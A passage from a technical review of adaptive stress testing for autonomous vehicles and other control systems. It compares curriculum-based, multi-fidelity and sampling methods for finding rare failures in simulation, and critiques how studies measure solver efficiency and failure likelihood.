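Later work in robotics uses several demonstrations at once. *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demonstration Efficiency* (2024) gives each demonstration its own reset point, because demonstrations of the same task may differ. Once the policy succeeds from the beginning of every demonstration, a second stage trains it on other starting conditions.

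*DiscoDemo* (2026) trains on 20 demonstrations in parallel. If a demonstration's reset point is at step $c$, a run starts from step $t$ with probability proportional to $0.5^{\,t-c}$, so about half the runs start at the reset point, a quarter start one step later, and so on. The later starting points give the policy some continued practice on what it has already learned. The reset point moves back only when at least nine of the last ten runs from it have succeeded, which is much stricter than the 20 percent threshold of Salimans and Chen.

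Neither method searches for failures, but the same schedule could improve 20 known failures of different kinds. Each failure would keep its own reset point, so a difficult one would not delay the others.

In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) use demonstrations to find failures. Their adversary can make small changes to a driving policy's observations only a few times per run, which makes successful attacks hard to find by trial and error. They collect successful attacks from adversaries trained earlier, train a network to imitate them, and then train a new adversary with reinforcement learning. A KL divergence penalty keeps the new adversary close to the imitator at first and shrinks as the adversary improves.

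This method does not need to return the simulator to an intermediate point, so it suits simulators that can neither save their state nor replay a run exactly. Fan and colleagues report more collisions and steadier training than with earlier attack methods. But the tester needs many successful attacks instead of one, and the simulation needed to produce them counts toward the method's total computation. The method also limits the size and number of the changes instead of measuring their probability, so it does not look for the most likely failure.

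### Starting points without a known failure

Other methods use restarts without first needing a failure. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) searches for a run that completes the task, backing up whenever it reaches a dead end. It then marks the states on the successful run where another choice led to a dead end. These boundary states are promising places to test an agent because a single mistake there can cause a failure.

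*Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) starts from a recorded drive, changes the car's position or velocity at some point, and restarts the simulation from the changed state. It looks for pairs of nearly identical states on either side of the boundary between safe driving and failure. To use such a state, an AST solver would still have to find disturbances that lead to it from the true start, and there may be no likely ones.

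Multilevel splitting avoids that problem because every run begins at the true start. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) simulates a group of runs and discards those that never come within a chosen distance of breaking a traffic rule. It replaces each discarded run with a copy of a surviving run up to the moment that run first came within the distance, then simulates the rest anew. It then repeats the process with a smaller distance.

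In the eight-step example, the distance measure could be the number of unusual disturbances since the start. If each level had 1,000 runs, about a tenth of them would survive. The procedure would take about 7,300 runs and end with about 100 failures. The product of the surviving fractions also estimates the total probability of failure, which AST does not estimate. But like other rare-event methods, splitting depends on a good distance measure.

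In *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, Kim and Choi (2026) start from a collision they construct. In a recorded traffic scene, they choose the moment when speeds around the target car are hardest to predict, and place a new car in contact with the target at a position and speed that fit the surrounding traffic. A neural network trained on real traffic then works backwards from the collision to generate the path that brought the new car there. An earlier method, Adv-BMT, placed the new car at random and always used the same collision time.

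To test the network, Kim and Choi had it reconstruct the past paths of real vehicles. Its best sample was off by 0.26 metres on average, compared with 0.42 metres for the network behind Adv-BMT, and it took 39 milliseconds instead of 536. Driving agents trained on the generated scenes had 31 percent fewer collisions in dangerous situations.

The constructed collision is certain only if the target car keeps to its recorded path. A driving program may detect the new car and brake, so a tester still has to run the scene with the program in control. If the target car still crashes, that run could serve as a demonstration for the backward algorithm, and the tester would not have to search through millions of harmless runs for a first failure.

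## Using failures from a cheap simulator to search a detailed one

The backward algorithm can also use a failure from a different simulator as its demonstration. In their 2021 study, Koren and colleagues first look for a failure in a low-fidelity simulator, which runs quickly because it leaves out details of the car, its sensors or its surroundings. They then use that failure to guide a search in a high-fidelity simulator, which is more realistic but usually takes much longer per step. Most of the trial and error therefore happens in the faster simulator.

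### Adapting a failure to the detailed simulator

The method has three stages:

1. AST searches the cheap simulator until it finds a failing run.
2. The tester converts the disturbances of this run into a form that the detailed simulator accepts. If the cheap simulator uses steps of 0.5 seconds and the detailed one uses steps of 0.1 seconds, each disturbance becomes five identical ones.
3. The backward algorithm trains a policy in the detailed simulator, with the converted run as its demonstration.

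The converted run may no longer end in a failure. For example, if the car just clips the pedestrian in the cheap simulator but brakes slightly harder in the detailed one, the same disturbances can produce a near miss. The moments before the near miss are still dangerous, so a policy that starts there may need to change only a few disturbances to cause a collision.

Matching the demonstration's score means little when the demonstration comes from another simulator, so Koren and colleagues changed the rules for moving the starting point back:

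- The starting point moves back as soon as the policy finds any failure, however unlikely.
- Training at each starting point stops after a maximum number of epochs, and the starting point then moves back even without a failure.
- If the policy still has no failure after five moves, the tester rejects the demonstration as spurious, meaning that the failure probably exists only in the cheap simulator.

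With a limit of five moves, the algorithm can reject a demonstration that would have worked. If each move goes back one step of 0.1 seconds, five moves cover only the last half second of the run. A pedestrian who accelerates at 1 metre per second squared for half a second gains 12.5 centimetres. That can turn a very narrow miss into a collision, but it can't close a one-metre gap.

### Four pairs of simulators

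Koren and colleagues tested the method on the crosswalk scene with four pairs of simulators. In the time-step case, the simpler simulator advances 0.5 seconds per step instead of 0.1. In the dynamics case, it rounds the simulation state to one decimal place to imitate less accurate physics. In the tracker case, it leaves out the filter that smooths the car's measurements of the pedestrian. The difference is largest in the perception case, where the car in the detailed simulator has to locate the pedestrian with simulated lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams.

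The measure was the number of steps in the detailed simulator needed to find a first failure. The new method started either with an untrained policy ("from scratch") or with the policy from the cheap simulator ("loaded").

| Case | Direct search | New method, from scratch | New method, loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time step | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Dynamics | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| Tracker | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
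| Perception | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible |

The new method needed between 2 and 21 times fewer steps in the detailed simulator than the direct search. Its final rewards were also better in every case, probably because the search in the less detailed simulator had already removed some unnecessary disturbances.

Koren and colleagues report one number per method and no repeated searches, so some of the differences could be luck. If the time to a first failure were purely random (exponentially distributed) and both methods had the same average, there would still be a 31 percent chance that a given method was at least 2.3 times faster than the other, as the untrained policy was in the time-step case. There would be about a 4 percent chance that it was at least 21 times faster, as in the perception case. The direct searches in the first three cases took nearly the same number of steps, which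 suggests that luck matters less than this calculation assumes.

The policy could not be loaded in the perception case because the disturbances have a different form in the two simulators. Where loading was possible, it gave the fastest results in the table, but Koren and colleagues note that loaded policies sometimes found no failure. One likely reason is that training in the less detailed simulator had already narrowed the range of disturbances that the policy tries. A tester could limit this risk by running the loaded policy for a small number of steps and then starting again from scratch if it finds no failure. In the tracker case, 5,000 wasted steps plus the 18,600 steps from scratch would still total only about half as many steps as the direct search.

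A solver can also reuse what it learned from earlier tests instead of from a less detailed simulator. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (Corso, 2021) uses learned weights to combine value functions from previous validation tasks, and reports that a new task then needs fewer samples.

### When the cheap steps pay for themselves

The step counts above leave out the work done in the cheap simulator. Let $D$ be the number of detailed steps in the direct search, $H$ the number in the new method, and $L$ the number of cheap steps. If a cheap step costs a fraction $r$ of a detailed one, the new method is cheaper when

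$$H + rL < D, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r < \frac{D-H}{L}.$$

The break-even values of $r$ are:

| Case | Cheap steps | Break-even, from scratch | Break-even, loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time step | 25,600 | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Dynamics | about 57,000 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Tracker | 112,000 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Perception | about 100,000 | 1.29 | not possible |

In the tracker case, the loaded policy saved about 42,000 steps in the detailed simulator but required 112,000 in the simpler one. It therefore reduces total compute only if a step in the simpler simulator takes less than 0.38 times the compute of a detailed one. In the perception case, the method would reduce compute even if both kinds of step took the same amount, because the two searches together took fewer steps than the direct search.

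The time-step case looks good in the table but saves almost no computation in practice. A simulator that advances in coarse steps needs fewer steps per run, but each step may take as much computation as a fine one. In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues found that the computation for a run in the driving simulator MetaDrive is proportional to the frame rate, so every frame takes the same amount. If coarse and fine steps took equal computation, the new method would need the equivalent of 45,360 steps from scratch, slightly more than the direct search, and 40,830 with the loaded policy, 9 percent fewer than the direct search.

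Simpler simulators are not always much faster than detailed ones, either. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) used two pairs of driving simulators in which a test ran only 1.8 to 4 times as fast in the simpler simulator as in the detailed one. In the tracker case, the loaded policy would cut total computing time by 31 percent if the simpler simulator's steps were 4 times as fast, but would raise it by 45 percent if they were 1.8 times as fast.

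The method makes most sense when the detailed simulator is extremely slow. Koren and colleagues also ran it on DriveSim, an industrial simulator made by NVIDIA, and found a failure in 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours, or about 9 seconds per step. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take four and a half days, and one of 135,000 steps would take two weeks. If a step in the faster simulator takes a millisecond, 112,000 of them take less than two minutes and add little to the total time. But they ran no direct search on DriveSim for comparison, so the test shows that the method can work there but doesn't show how much time it saves.

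### Failures that exist in only one simulator

Each spurious demonstration uses detailed steps before the tester rejects it. Koren and colleagues give neither the maximum number of epochs nor the number of demonstrations they rejected. If the limit were ten epochs of 500 steps each, and training reached it at five starting points, each rejection would use 25,000 detailed steps. In the tracker case, the loaded policy would still use fewer detailed steps than the direct search after one such rejection, but not after two.

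Failures that exist only in the detailed simulator are a more serious problem, because a search of the cheap simulator can't supply a demonstration of them. If the cheap simulator gives the car the pedestrian's exact position, it will never produce a collision in which the car's camera fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes. The backward algorithm might find such a failure while adapting a different one, but only if the two are similar. Testers who use this method therefore still need to do some direct search in the detailed simulator, especially for faults in anything the cheap one leaves out.

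These failures can be common. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator, with two driving programs, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. The simulators agreed on whether the car failed in 78.5 percent of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3 percent for FrenetiX. Nearly all of this agreement came from scenarios that the car passed in both simulators, and it failed in both in only 1.7 percent of all scenarios. Failures that occurred only in the detailed simulator were more common than failures that occurred only in the simple one.

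In one of the study's scenarios, another vehicle cuts in front of the car. Six searches in the low-fidelity simulator, with about 600 tests each, found no failure that also occurred in the detailed simulator. Searches run directly in the detailed simulator found 129 failures on average, with about half as many tests. Repeating a scenario unchanged in the detailed simulator is a stricter test than the backward algorithm requires, because the algorithm can adapt a failure that does not carry over exactly. Even so, a tester who searched only the low-fidelity simulator could easily have concluded that the car handles this situation well.

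### Switching simulators during the search

*Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) criticises the method of Koren and colleagues for passing information only from the simpler simulator to the detailed one. Beard and Baheri's solver moves to the detailed simulator once it has repeatedly reached situations it has learned well, and can return to the simpler one when it reaches unfamiliar situations. It also uses results from the detailed simulator to correct what it learned in the simpler one.

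They tested the method on a four-by-four grid, where the solver tries to intercept another player. The simpler simulator leaves out puddles that delay the players. Early in the search, the method found up to six times as many failures per sample as a solver that used only the detailed simulator, but this advantage disappeared once both had learned the grid. The method has to count how often it has tried each move in each situation, which is easy on 16 squares but impractical for the six continuous disturbances at the crosswalk.

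Most later methods choose the settings of a whole scenario instead of a disturbance at every step. Many use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next test. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024) uses Bayesian optimisation to choose both the test and the simulator. *SAVME* (2023) describes a method for a single simulator with many adjustable settings. The method learns how detailed each setting needs to be while it learns where the failures are.

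*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues at the self-driving car company Waymo, 2024) chooses the evaluation that is expected to reduce uncertainty most per unit of computation. Each evaluation simulates how a recorded traffic situation might continue, using 32 continuations for a full evaluation and 5 for a reduced one.

After a search with a budget of 50 full evaluations, they drew a sample five times as large as the number of failures in the data. The sample contained 51 percent of the failures when the search had used both kinds of evaluation, compared with 39 percent when it had used only full evaluations. The sample also gives an estimate of the total failure rate. However, the cheap evaluation is only a noisier measurement from the same simulator, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a cheap simulator leaves out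 the cause of a failure.

Osikowicz and colleagues vary the frame rate between 10 and 60 frames per second. In 92.5 percent of 1,000 random scenarios, moving from one frame rate to the next changed the driving score by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their solver picks the scenario that looks most promising at 60 frames per second, then runs it at the lowest frame rate that should give nearly the same score. The solver is also meant to run a tenth of the tests at 60 frames per second regardless, to keep misleading results from dominating the search.

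Over 50 repeated searches, using lower frame rates was 16.8 percent more efficient than always using the full rate, as measured by how close the search had come to the worst scenario, averaged over the whole budget. The advantage was statistically significant after a sixth of the budget, but not after a third or at the end. Lower frame rates therefore helped testers with little computing time but did not lead to more severe failures by the end of the search.

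### Predicting when the simulators agree

Sorokin and colleagues train a classifier to predict whether the cheap and detailed simulators will agree on a scenario. An evolutionary search proposes scenarios, and SimFusion runs each one in the cheap simulator if the predicted chance of agreement is above 80 percent. Otherwise it uses the detailed one. They compared this with searches in a single simulator and with a surrogate that predicts how dangerous a scenario is. The average numbers of failures that also occurred in the detailed simulator were:

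| Scenario | Cheap only | Detailed only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses the road | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Vehicle cuts in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Lane change on a highway | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed-only search on average, with 31 percent fewer runs in the detailed simulator. Sorokin and colleagues attribute the gain to the classifier, but their comparison with a random choice of simulator suggests that the classifier explains only part of it. SimFusion found 17 percent more failures than random choice for Autoware Mini and 22 percent more for FrenetiX. Random choice must therefore have found about 1.8 and 2.2 times as many failures as the detailed-only search, respectively, which is most of the improvement. Faster tests can't fully explain the gain either, because SimFusion ran slightly fewer tests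 than the detailed-only search in the cut-in scenario.

The classifier also needs training data from both simulators. For the pedestrian scenario, collecting it took 7.4 hours, more than twice as long as one search. Spread over six searches, this raises the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds. With only one search, the average would be about 152 seconds, compared with 142 for the detailed-only search, so the classifier saves time only if it is used for at least two searches.

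SimFusion still misses failures when it relies too readily on the simpler simulator. Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of scenarios in the detailed simulator after the car had passed them in the simpler one. Of these, the car failed 20 percent of the pedestrian scenarios and 16 percent of the highway scenarios.

A failure in a detailed simulator can be spurious too, if it comes from a quirk of that simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, run every test in two simulators and favour tests that fail in both. They tested lane-keeping programs and counted a failure as valid if it also occurred in the other simulators. On average, 70 percent of the failures found by two-simulator searches were valid, compared with 47 percent for single-simulator searches. For AST, a tester could run only the final failure in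 a second simulator, which would add very little computation.

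## What the comparisons between solvers measure

Researchers have ranked AST solvers by iterations, calls to the simulator, steps to the first failure, number of failures and best reward. Each measure leaves out part of the work or part of the result, so the ranking can change with the measure used.

### Iterations, calls and hours

In the first crosswalk study, Koren and colleagues compared solvers by counting calls to the step function, which took up most of the computing time. They did not compare iterations or clock time because they had written tree search and TRPO as separate programs. The number of calls does not depend on the hardware or on the efficiency of the solver's code. Koren and Kochenderfer went back to iterations when they tested Go-Explore. Both training stages ran for 100 iterations, so they look equally long on a graph, although the second used batches ten times as large.

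Call counts leave out the solver's own computation, such as neural network updates. Equal counts can also involve different amounts of simulation. In the ship tests of Sitorus and colleagues, every solver made 10 million decisions, but the simulated time between decisions varied. If each solver's runs were as long as those of its finished policy, 10 million decisions would amount to about 1.7 million runs for recurrent PPO and 1.4 million for soft actor-critic, whose ships turn more often.

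### First failures, failure counts and failure rates

The number of runs to a first failure depends heavily on luck. If every run has the same small chance of failing, the standard deviation of this number is about as large as its average. A researcher would then need 25 searches to estimate the average with a standard error of 20 percent.

Failure counts are steadier, but the ranking can depend on the unit. Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, trained a car to cause accidents among the vehicles behind it without crashing itself. They compared soft actor-critic, which controlled the throttle and steering directly, with the cross-entropy method, which worked from a template for the manoeuvre. The last column follows from the two before it:

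| Scene | Method | Failures in 1,000 runs | Seconds per run | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lane platoon | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 | 528 |
| Single-lane platoon | Soft actor-critic | 104 | 7.3 | 51 |
| Multi-lane highway | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 | 193 |
| Multi-lane highway | Soft actor-critic | 155 | 7.2 | 77 |

On the highway, soft actor-critic found 31 percent more failures per run, but the cross-entropy method found 2.5 times as many per hour.

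A count of failures also doesn't measure how different they are. Chang and colleagues measured variety in two ways, and on the highway the cross-entropy method did better by one measure and soft actor-critic by the other.

The collision rate in the ship tests measures how well a finished policy performs. Recurrent PPO simulated roughly 17,000 runs for each of the 100 traffic situations during training, and a collision in any of those runs would have been a valid failure. The published rate of 67 percent counts only collisions the policy caused after training. Sitorus and colleagues did not test random waypoints, which might have found collisions in just as many situations with 17,000 tries each. They also describe two situations in which the other ships could not have intercepted the ship under test, so even a perfect solver would score below 100 percent.

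### Likelihood and the Mahalanobis distance

The best reward comes closest to AST's goal, but in the crosswalk studies it does not measure probability correctly. Apart from a constant, a disturbance at a Mahalanobis distance of $M$ lowers the true log-probability by $M^2/2$. The first crosswalk study instead adds up $\log(1+M)$ and the Go-Explore study adds up $M$, and leaving out the square can reverse a ranking.

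For example, two failing runs, A and B, might each have ten steps. In run A, one disturbance has $M=10$ and the other nine are exactly average. In run B, all ten disturbances have $M=1.5$.

| Cost of the run | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of $\log(1+M)$ | 2.4 | 9.2 |
| Sum of $M$ | 10 | 15 |
| Sum of $M^2/2$ (true log-probability) | 50 | 11.25 |

Both crosswalk rewards prefer run A, but run B has a probability density about $7 \times 10^{16}$ times as high.

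Spreading a fixed total $S$ of Mahalanobis distance $M$ evenly over $n$ steps, instead of putting it all into one, leaves the sum of $M$ unchanged. The penalty under the true log-probability falls from $S^2/2$ to $S^2/(2n)$, while the sum of $\log(1+M)$ rises. The true log-probability therefore favours a long, gentle push, and the logarithmic reward favours one violent movement. Even a perfect solver with the logarithmic reward could return a failure in which a pedestrian lurches into the road when a slightly unsteady walk would be far more likely.

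For a given sum, the true cost is lowest when the sum is spread evenly across the steps. This limits how likely Go-Explore's collisions in the hard scene can have been. Their scores lie roughly between −1,500 and −500 over at most 100 steps, so their true costs are at least 1,250 for the best and 11,250 for the worst. The average true cost of a 100-step run drawn from the probability model is 300.

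### Did the formula put tree search at a disadvantage?

Sensor errors account for much of the gap between tree search and TRPO in the first crosswalk study. When Koren and colleagues recalculated the tree search scores without these errors, the gap shrank by 60 of its 69 points in the first scene, 23 of 36 in the second and 57 of 109 in the third.

The formula exaggerates the penalty for very small errors. At $M=0.1$, $\log(1+M)$ is 0.095, while the true penalty is 0.005. Tree search draws the leftover errors from the probability model, so they should be of ordinary size for that model, although Koren and colleagues describe them as very small numbers. The formula understates the penalty for ordinary errors. For one pedestrian, a step with ordinary sensor errors and no acceleration has a penalty of about 1.03 under the formula and 2 in true log-probability.

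However, the formula underpenalizes large movements much more than small ones. It gives an acceleration with $M=14$ a penalty of 2.7, equal to 2.6 steps of sensor noise. The true penalty is 98, equal to 49 steps. The formula therefore gives noise too much weight in any run that also contains a hard swerve.

In the second scene, where the pedestrian starts 4 metres from the lane's centre, the scores are far enough apart to show that TRPO almost certainly found a likelier collision than tree search did. Tree search scored −38 over at most 100 steps, which implies a true cost of at least 10.7. TRPO scored −1.7, which implies a true cost of at most 10.0, reached only if a single disturbance produced the whole score. Rounding in the published scores could close the gap between these bounds, but about 32 steps of ordinary random disturbances would explain the tree search score, and those have a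 true cost of 96.

The ranking of the two solvers in the first scene is uncertain. The tree search score of −131 implies a true cost of at least 366. A single disturbance with $M=27$ would account for only 3.3 of TRPO's 62 penalty points but would add 365 to its true cost. Whether TRPO's pedestrian, who turns towards the car, made such a movement depends partly on an ambiguity in the paper, which gives the pedestrian's lateral acceleration a $\sigma$ of 0.01 but also calls this number a diagonal element of the covariance matrix. $M=27$ is a gentle 0.27 metres per second squared if 0.01 is the standard deviation, but a violent 2.7 if it is the variance. Recalculating both runs with $M^2/2$ would settle the ranking, but this requires the recorded disturbances.

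### Repeated runs

The ship tests show that a single training can mislead. In the first training of each solver, recurrent PPO caused collisions in 68 percent of the situations and ordinary PPO in 58 percent. Averaged over five trainings, the difference was only 1.6 points. If a researcher picked one of the five trainings of each solver at random, ordinary PPO would have the higher collision rate 36 percent of the time.

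Given the variation that Sitorus and colleagues observed, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as 1.6 points would require about 90 trainings of each solver. That would take nearly three years of computing on one of their 64-core machines.

PPO and tree search each searched the hard crosswalk scene only once, and both failed. At the 95 percent confidence level, one failed search is compatible with a success rate as high as 95 percent. Ten failures in ten searches would lower this limit to 26 percent. But even ten searches per solver can reveal only large differences. If one solver succeeds every time, the other must fail at least five times for Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two success rates, to give a p-value below 0.05.

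### Tuning and the concentration of the evidence

Tuning can improve a solver's score without adding to its reported number of simulator calls. Koren and colleagues reduced TRPO's batch size until a further reduction made the results too erratic, and settled on 4,000. A smaller batch directly lowers the number of simulator calls, the measure on which TRPO did better. For tree search, they report trying three horizons. Neither solver's total includes the calls made during tuning.

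Giving every solver the same settings does not ensure a fair comparison. Sitorus and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003 for all three solvers for fairness, but a rate that suits PPO may not suit soft actor-critic, whose collision rate in the truck tests depended heavily on this setting. A fairer comparison would give each solver the same number of simulations for tuning, then test it on scenes not used for tuning.

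Koren and Kochenderfer at Stanford University, with various co-authors, ran all the crosswalk experiments with TRPO, recurrent networks, Go-Explore and the backward algorithm, using versions of the same scene. NASA, Chalmers University of Technology, the ship researchers and the entrants in the falsification competition described below did not use Go-Explore or the backward algorithm in their tests, so nearly all the evidence for using these two algorithms in AST comes from one group.

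### NASA's test with a known failure probability

Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, tested reinforcement learning at NASA's Ames Research Center on a problem simple enough to solve exactly. A small aircraft approaches a runway with a random sideways offset (standard deviation 0.1), and a random gust (standard deviation 0.03) pushes it sideways in each of ten steps. The run fails if the aircraft ends up more than 1 unit from the centre line. The aircraft does not correct its course, so the final offset is normally distributed and the exact probability of failure is $4.02 \times 10^{-13}$. Random testing would produce about one failure in every 2.5 trillion runs.

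They trained soft actor-critic for 25,000 runs, with a reward for each step that brought the aircraft closer to failure. The resulting policy caused failures on both sides of the runway. They then used it for importance sampling, which deliberately makes failures common and corrects for this afterwards. At each step, they drew the gust from the original model with a probability of 5 percent, and otherwise from a copy of the model centred on the policy's choice. The estimated failure probability is

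$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x^{(i)})\,\frac{p(x^{(i)})}{q(x^{(i)})},$$

where $f$ is one for a failing run and zero otherwise, $p$ is the run's density under the original model, and $q$ is its density under the altered one.

After 10 million such runs, the estimate was $3.25 \times 10^{-13}$, 19 percent too low, with a standard deviation of $1.38 \times 10^{-13}$. Random testing would need over a million times as many runs for the same relative precision. Estimating the probability took 400 times as many runs as training the policy, so a method that finds failures in relatively few runs may need many more to measure risk.

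Lipkis and Agogino warn that undertrained policies consistently produce estimates that are too low, which would make a system look safer than it is. They also expect the estimates to get worse over longer runs. The example confirms that the calculation works, but a passive aircraft with a distance reward is far easier to analyse than a collision avoidance system that reacts. Lipkis and Agogino also report a test on ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones, in which a trained policy caused a near-collision in 97 percent of runs, but they give no comparison with another solver.

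Their paper criticises reporting the density of a single failure, because readers may mistake a tiny density for a tiny risk. The runway example shows that readers could also mistake a high density for a high risk. The most likely failing run, counting the initial offset and all ten gusts, has a density of about 2.6, although the probability of failure is less than one in a trillion. If the offset and gusts were measured in units one tenth the size, the same density would be $2.6 \times 10^{-11}$.

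If two runs have equal length and use the same model, the ratio of these densities shows which run's close neighbourhood is more probable. Lipkis and Agogino therefore go too far in saying that the densities are not meaningful even in relative terms.

### Reinforcement learning against exact analysis

Reachability analysis can calculate exactly which starting states allow some series of disturbances to force a system into failure. Where it is feasible, it can show whether a solver that found no failures missed any. Johansson, Molina Acosta and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning as an Alternative to Reachability Analysis for Falsification*, used it to check a PPO solver that was testing an adaptive cruise controller, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle in front.

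Reported agreement between the two methods was good. PPO's value network also gave an indication of how easily each starting state leads to failure. Exact reachability analysis needs equations for the whole system, which driving simulators often don't provide, and its computing time grows exponentially with the number of variables. PPO covered a larger range of states and disturbances and could handle saturation, where a control reaches its physical limit. In a preliminary test on a steering controller with more variables, PPO found failures where reachability analysis did not finish in a reasonable time.

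The cruise controller is linear and has few variables, so agreement there is weak evidence that PPO would find every failure of a complex driving program. The test also checks whether failures are possible, not whether PPO finds the most likely one. Johansson (2021), in *Machine Learning Based Methods for Virtual Validation of Autonomous Driving*, acknowledges that PPO needed many simulator calls even for this simple system and that the approach may not be feasible for a very complex simulator.

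### The 2026 falsification competition

A yearly competition compares tools for falsification, the search for any input that makes a system break a stated requirement. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that AST studies could adopt. Each tool searches ten times per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per search, and random testing serves as a baseline. The organisers also check that the submitted inputs cause failures. They could not confirm some of FalCAuN's results, partly because that tool ignores what happens between its sampled time points.

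One new entrant, CRLFal, uses reinforcement learning. After each part of a run, it calculates how much the latest behaviour contributed to breaking the requirement and uses the result as a reward. Its results for an automatic transmission include:

| Requirement | Random testing: successes | Average simulations | CRLFal: successes | Average simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 of 10 | none | 10 of 10 | 30.7 |
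| Engine speed stays below 4,750 for 10 seconds | 10 of 10 | 7.6 | 10 of 10 | 20.7 |
| First gear, once engaged, stays engaged for 2.5 seconds | 1 of 10 | 923 | 10 of 10 | 40.7 |
| The same for second gear | 10 of 10 | 4.1 | 10 of 10 | 13.2 |
| The same for fourth gear | 3 of 10 | 932 | 10 of 10 | 23.3 |

CRLFal did much better than random testing where random testing rarely succeeded, and somewhat worse where failures were common. Each of its searches was limited to 100 simulations, so reinforcement learning does not always need hundreds of thousands of runs. But the columns are not strictly comparable, because CRLFal's figures come from a version of the task that prescribes the form of the input signals, while the random baseline comes from a version that leaves the form open. CRLFal also receives detailed guidance at every stage and does not look for likely failures, so its results don't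 show how reinforcement learning performs with a sparse reward.

The average number of simulations includes only successful searches, so it understates how many simulations a tool needs when its searches often find no failure. For the fourth-gear requirement, random testing averaged 932 simulations and ARIsTEO, a tool that searches a fast surrogate, averaged 740. But ARIsTEO found a failure in all ten searches, while random testing found one in only three. Counting its seven unsuccessful searches, random testing used 4,432 simulations per failure found, six times as many as ARIsTEO.

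The tools followed common rules but did not compete on equal terms. ATheNA's entrants reverse-engineered the model and wrote a search score for each requirement by hand. FlexiFal's entrants used trial and error to find the smallest initial data set that still led to failures. The simulation counts don't include either kind of preparation. Ψ-TaLiRo, by contrast, had one limit of 1,500 simulations for all of a model's requirements combined.

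### Methods that sample many failures

Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues (2025), in the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, treat finding a failure, sampling from the distribution of failures and estimating the probability of failure as separate problems. The distribution of failures is

$$p_F(x) = \frac{f(x)\,p(x)}{\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the total probability of failure. AST looks for the single run at which this density is highest. A sampling method tries to produce failing runs in proportion to their probability, so it should find common kinds of failure often and rare kinds occasionally.

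Average likelihood is an unfair way to compare a sampler with an AST solver, because a sampler draws typical failures and these contain random variation that plays no part in causing them. The most likely failure, which an AST solver looks for, has no such variation. At the crosswalk, 50 steps with six disturbances each make 300 random numbers, and each lowers a failure's score by about half a point. A perfect sampler's failures would score roughly 150 points lower on average than the best failure from a perfect AST solver.

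In the truck tests of Warner and colleagues, by contrast, the collisions found by diffusion-based sampling were on average far more likely than those found by soft actor-critic. The collisions soft actor-critic found must therefore have been much less likely than the most likely one. The diffusion average comes from only about nine collisions in 300 test runs, too few to show whether the method found every important kind of failure.

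Lipkis and Agogino describe combining the two approaches using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from one run and repeatedly proposes small changes, accepting or rejecting them so that over time it visits failing runs in proportion to their probability. A trained AST policy can supply the starting run, so the sampler can skip the long initial search for a region where failures occur. Lipkis and Agogino expect this combination to avoid the instability of importance sampling, but a sampler that makes only small changes may still take a very long time to move from one kind of failure to another.
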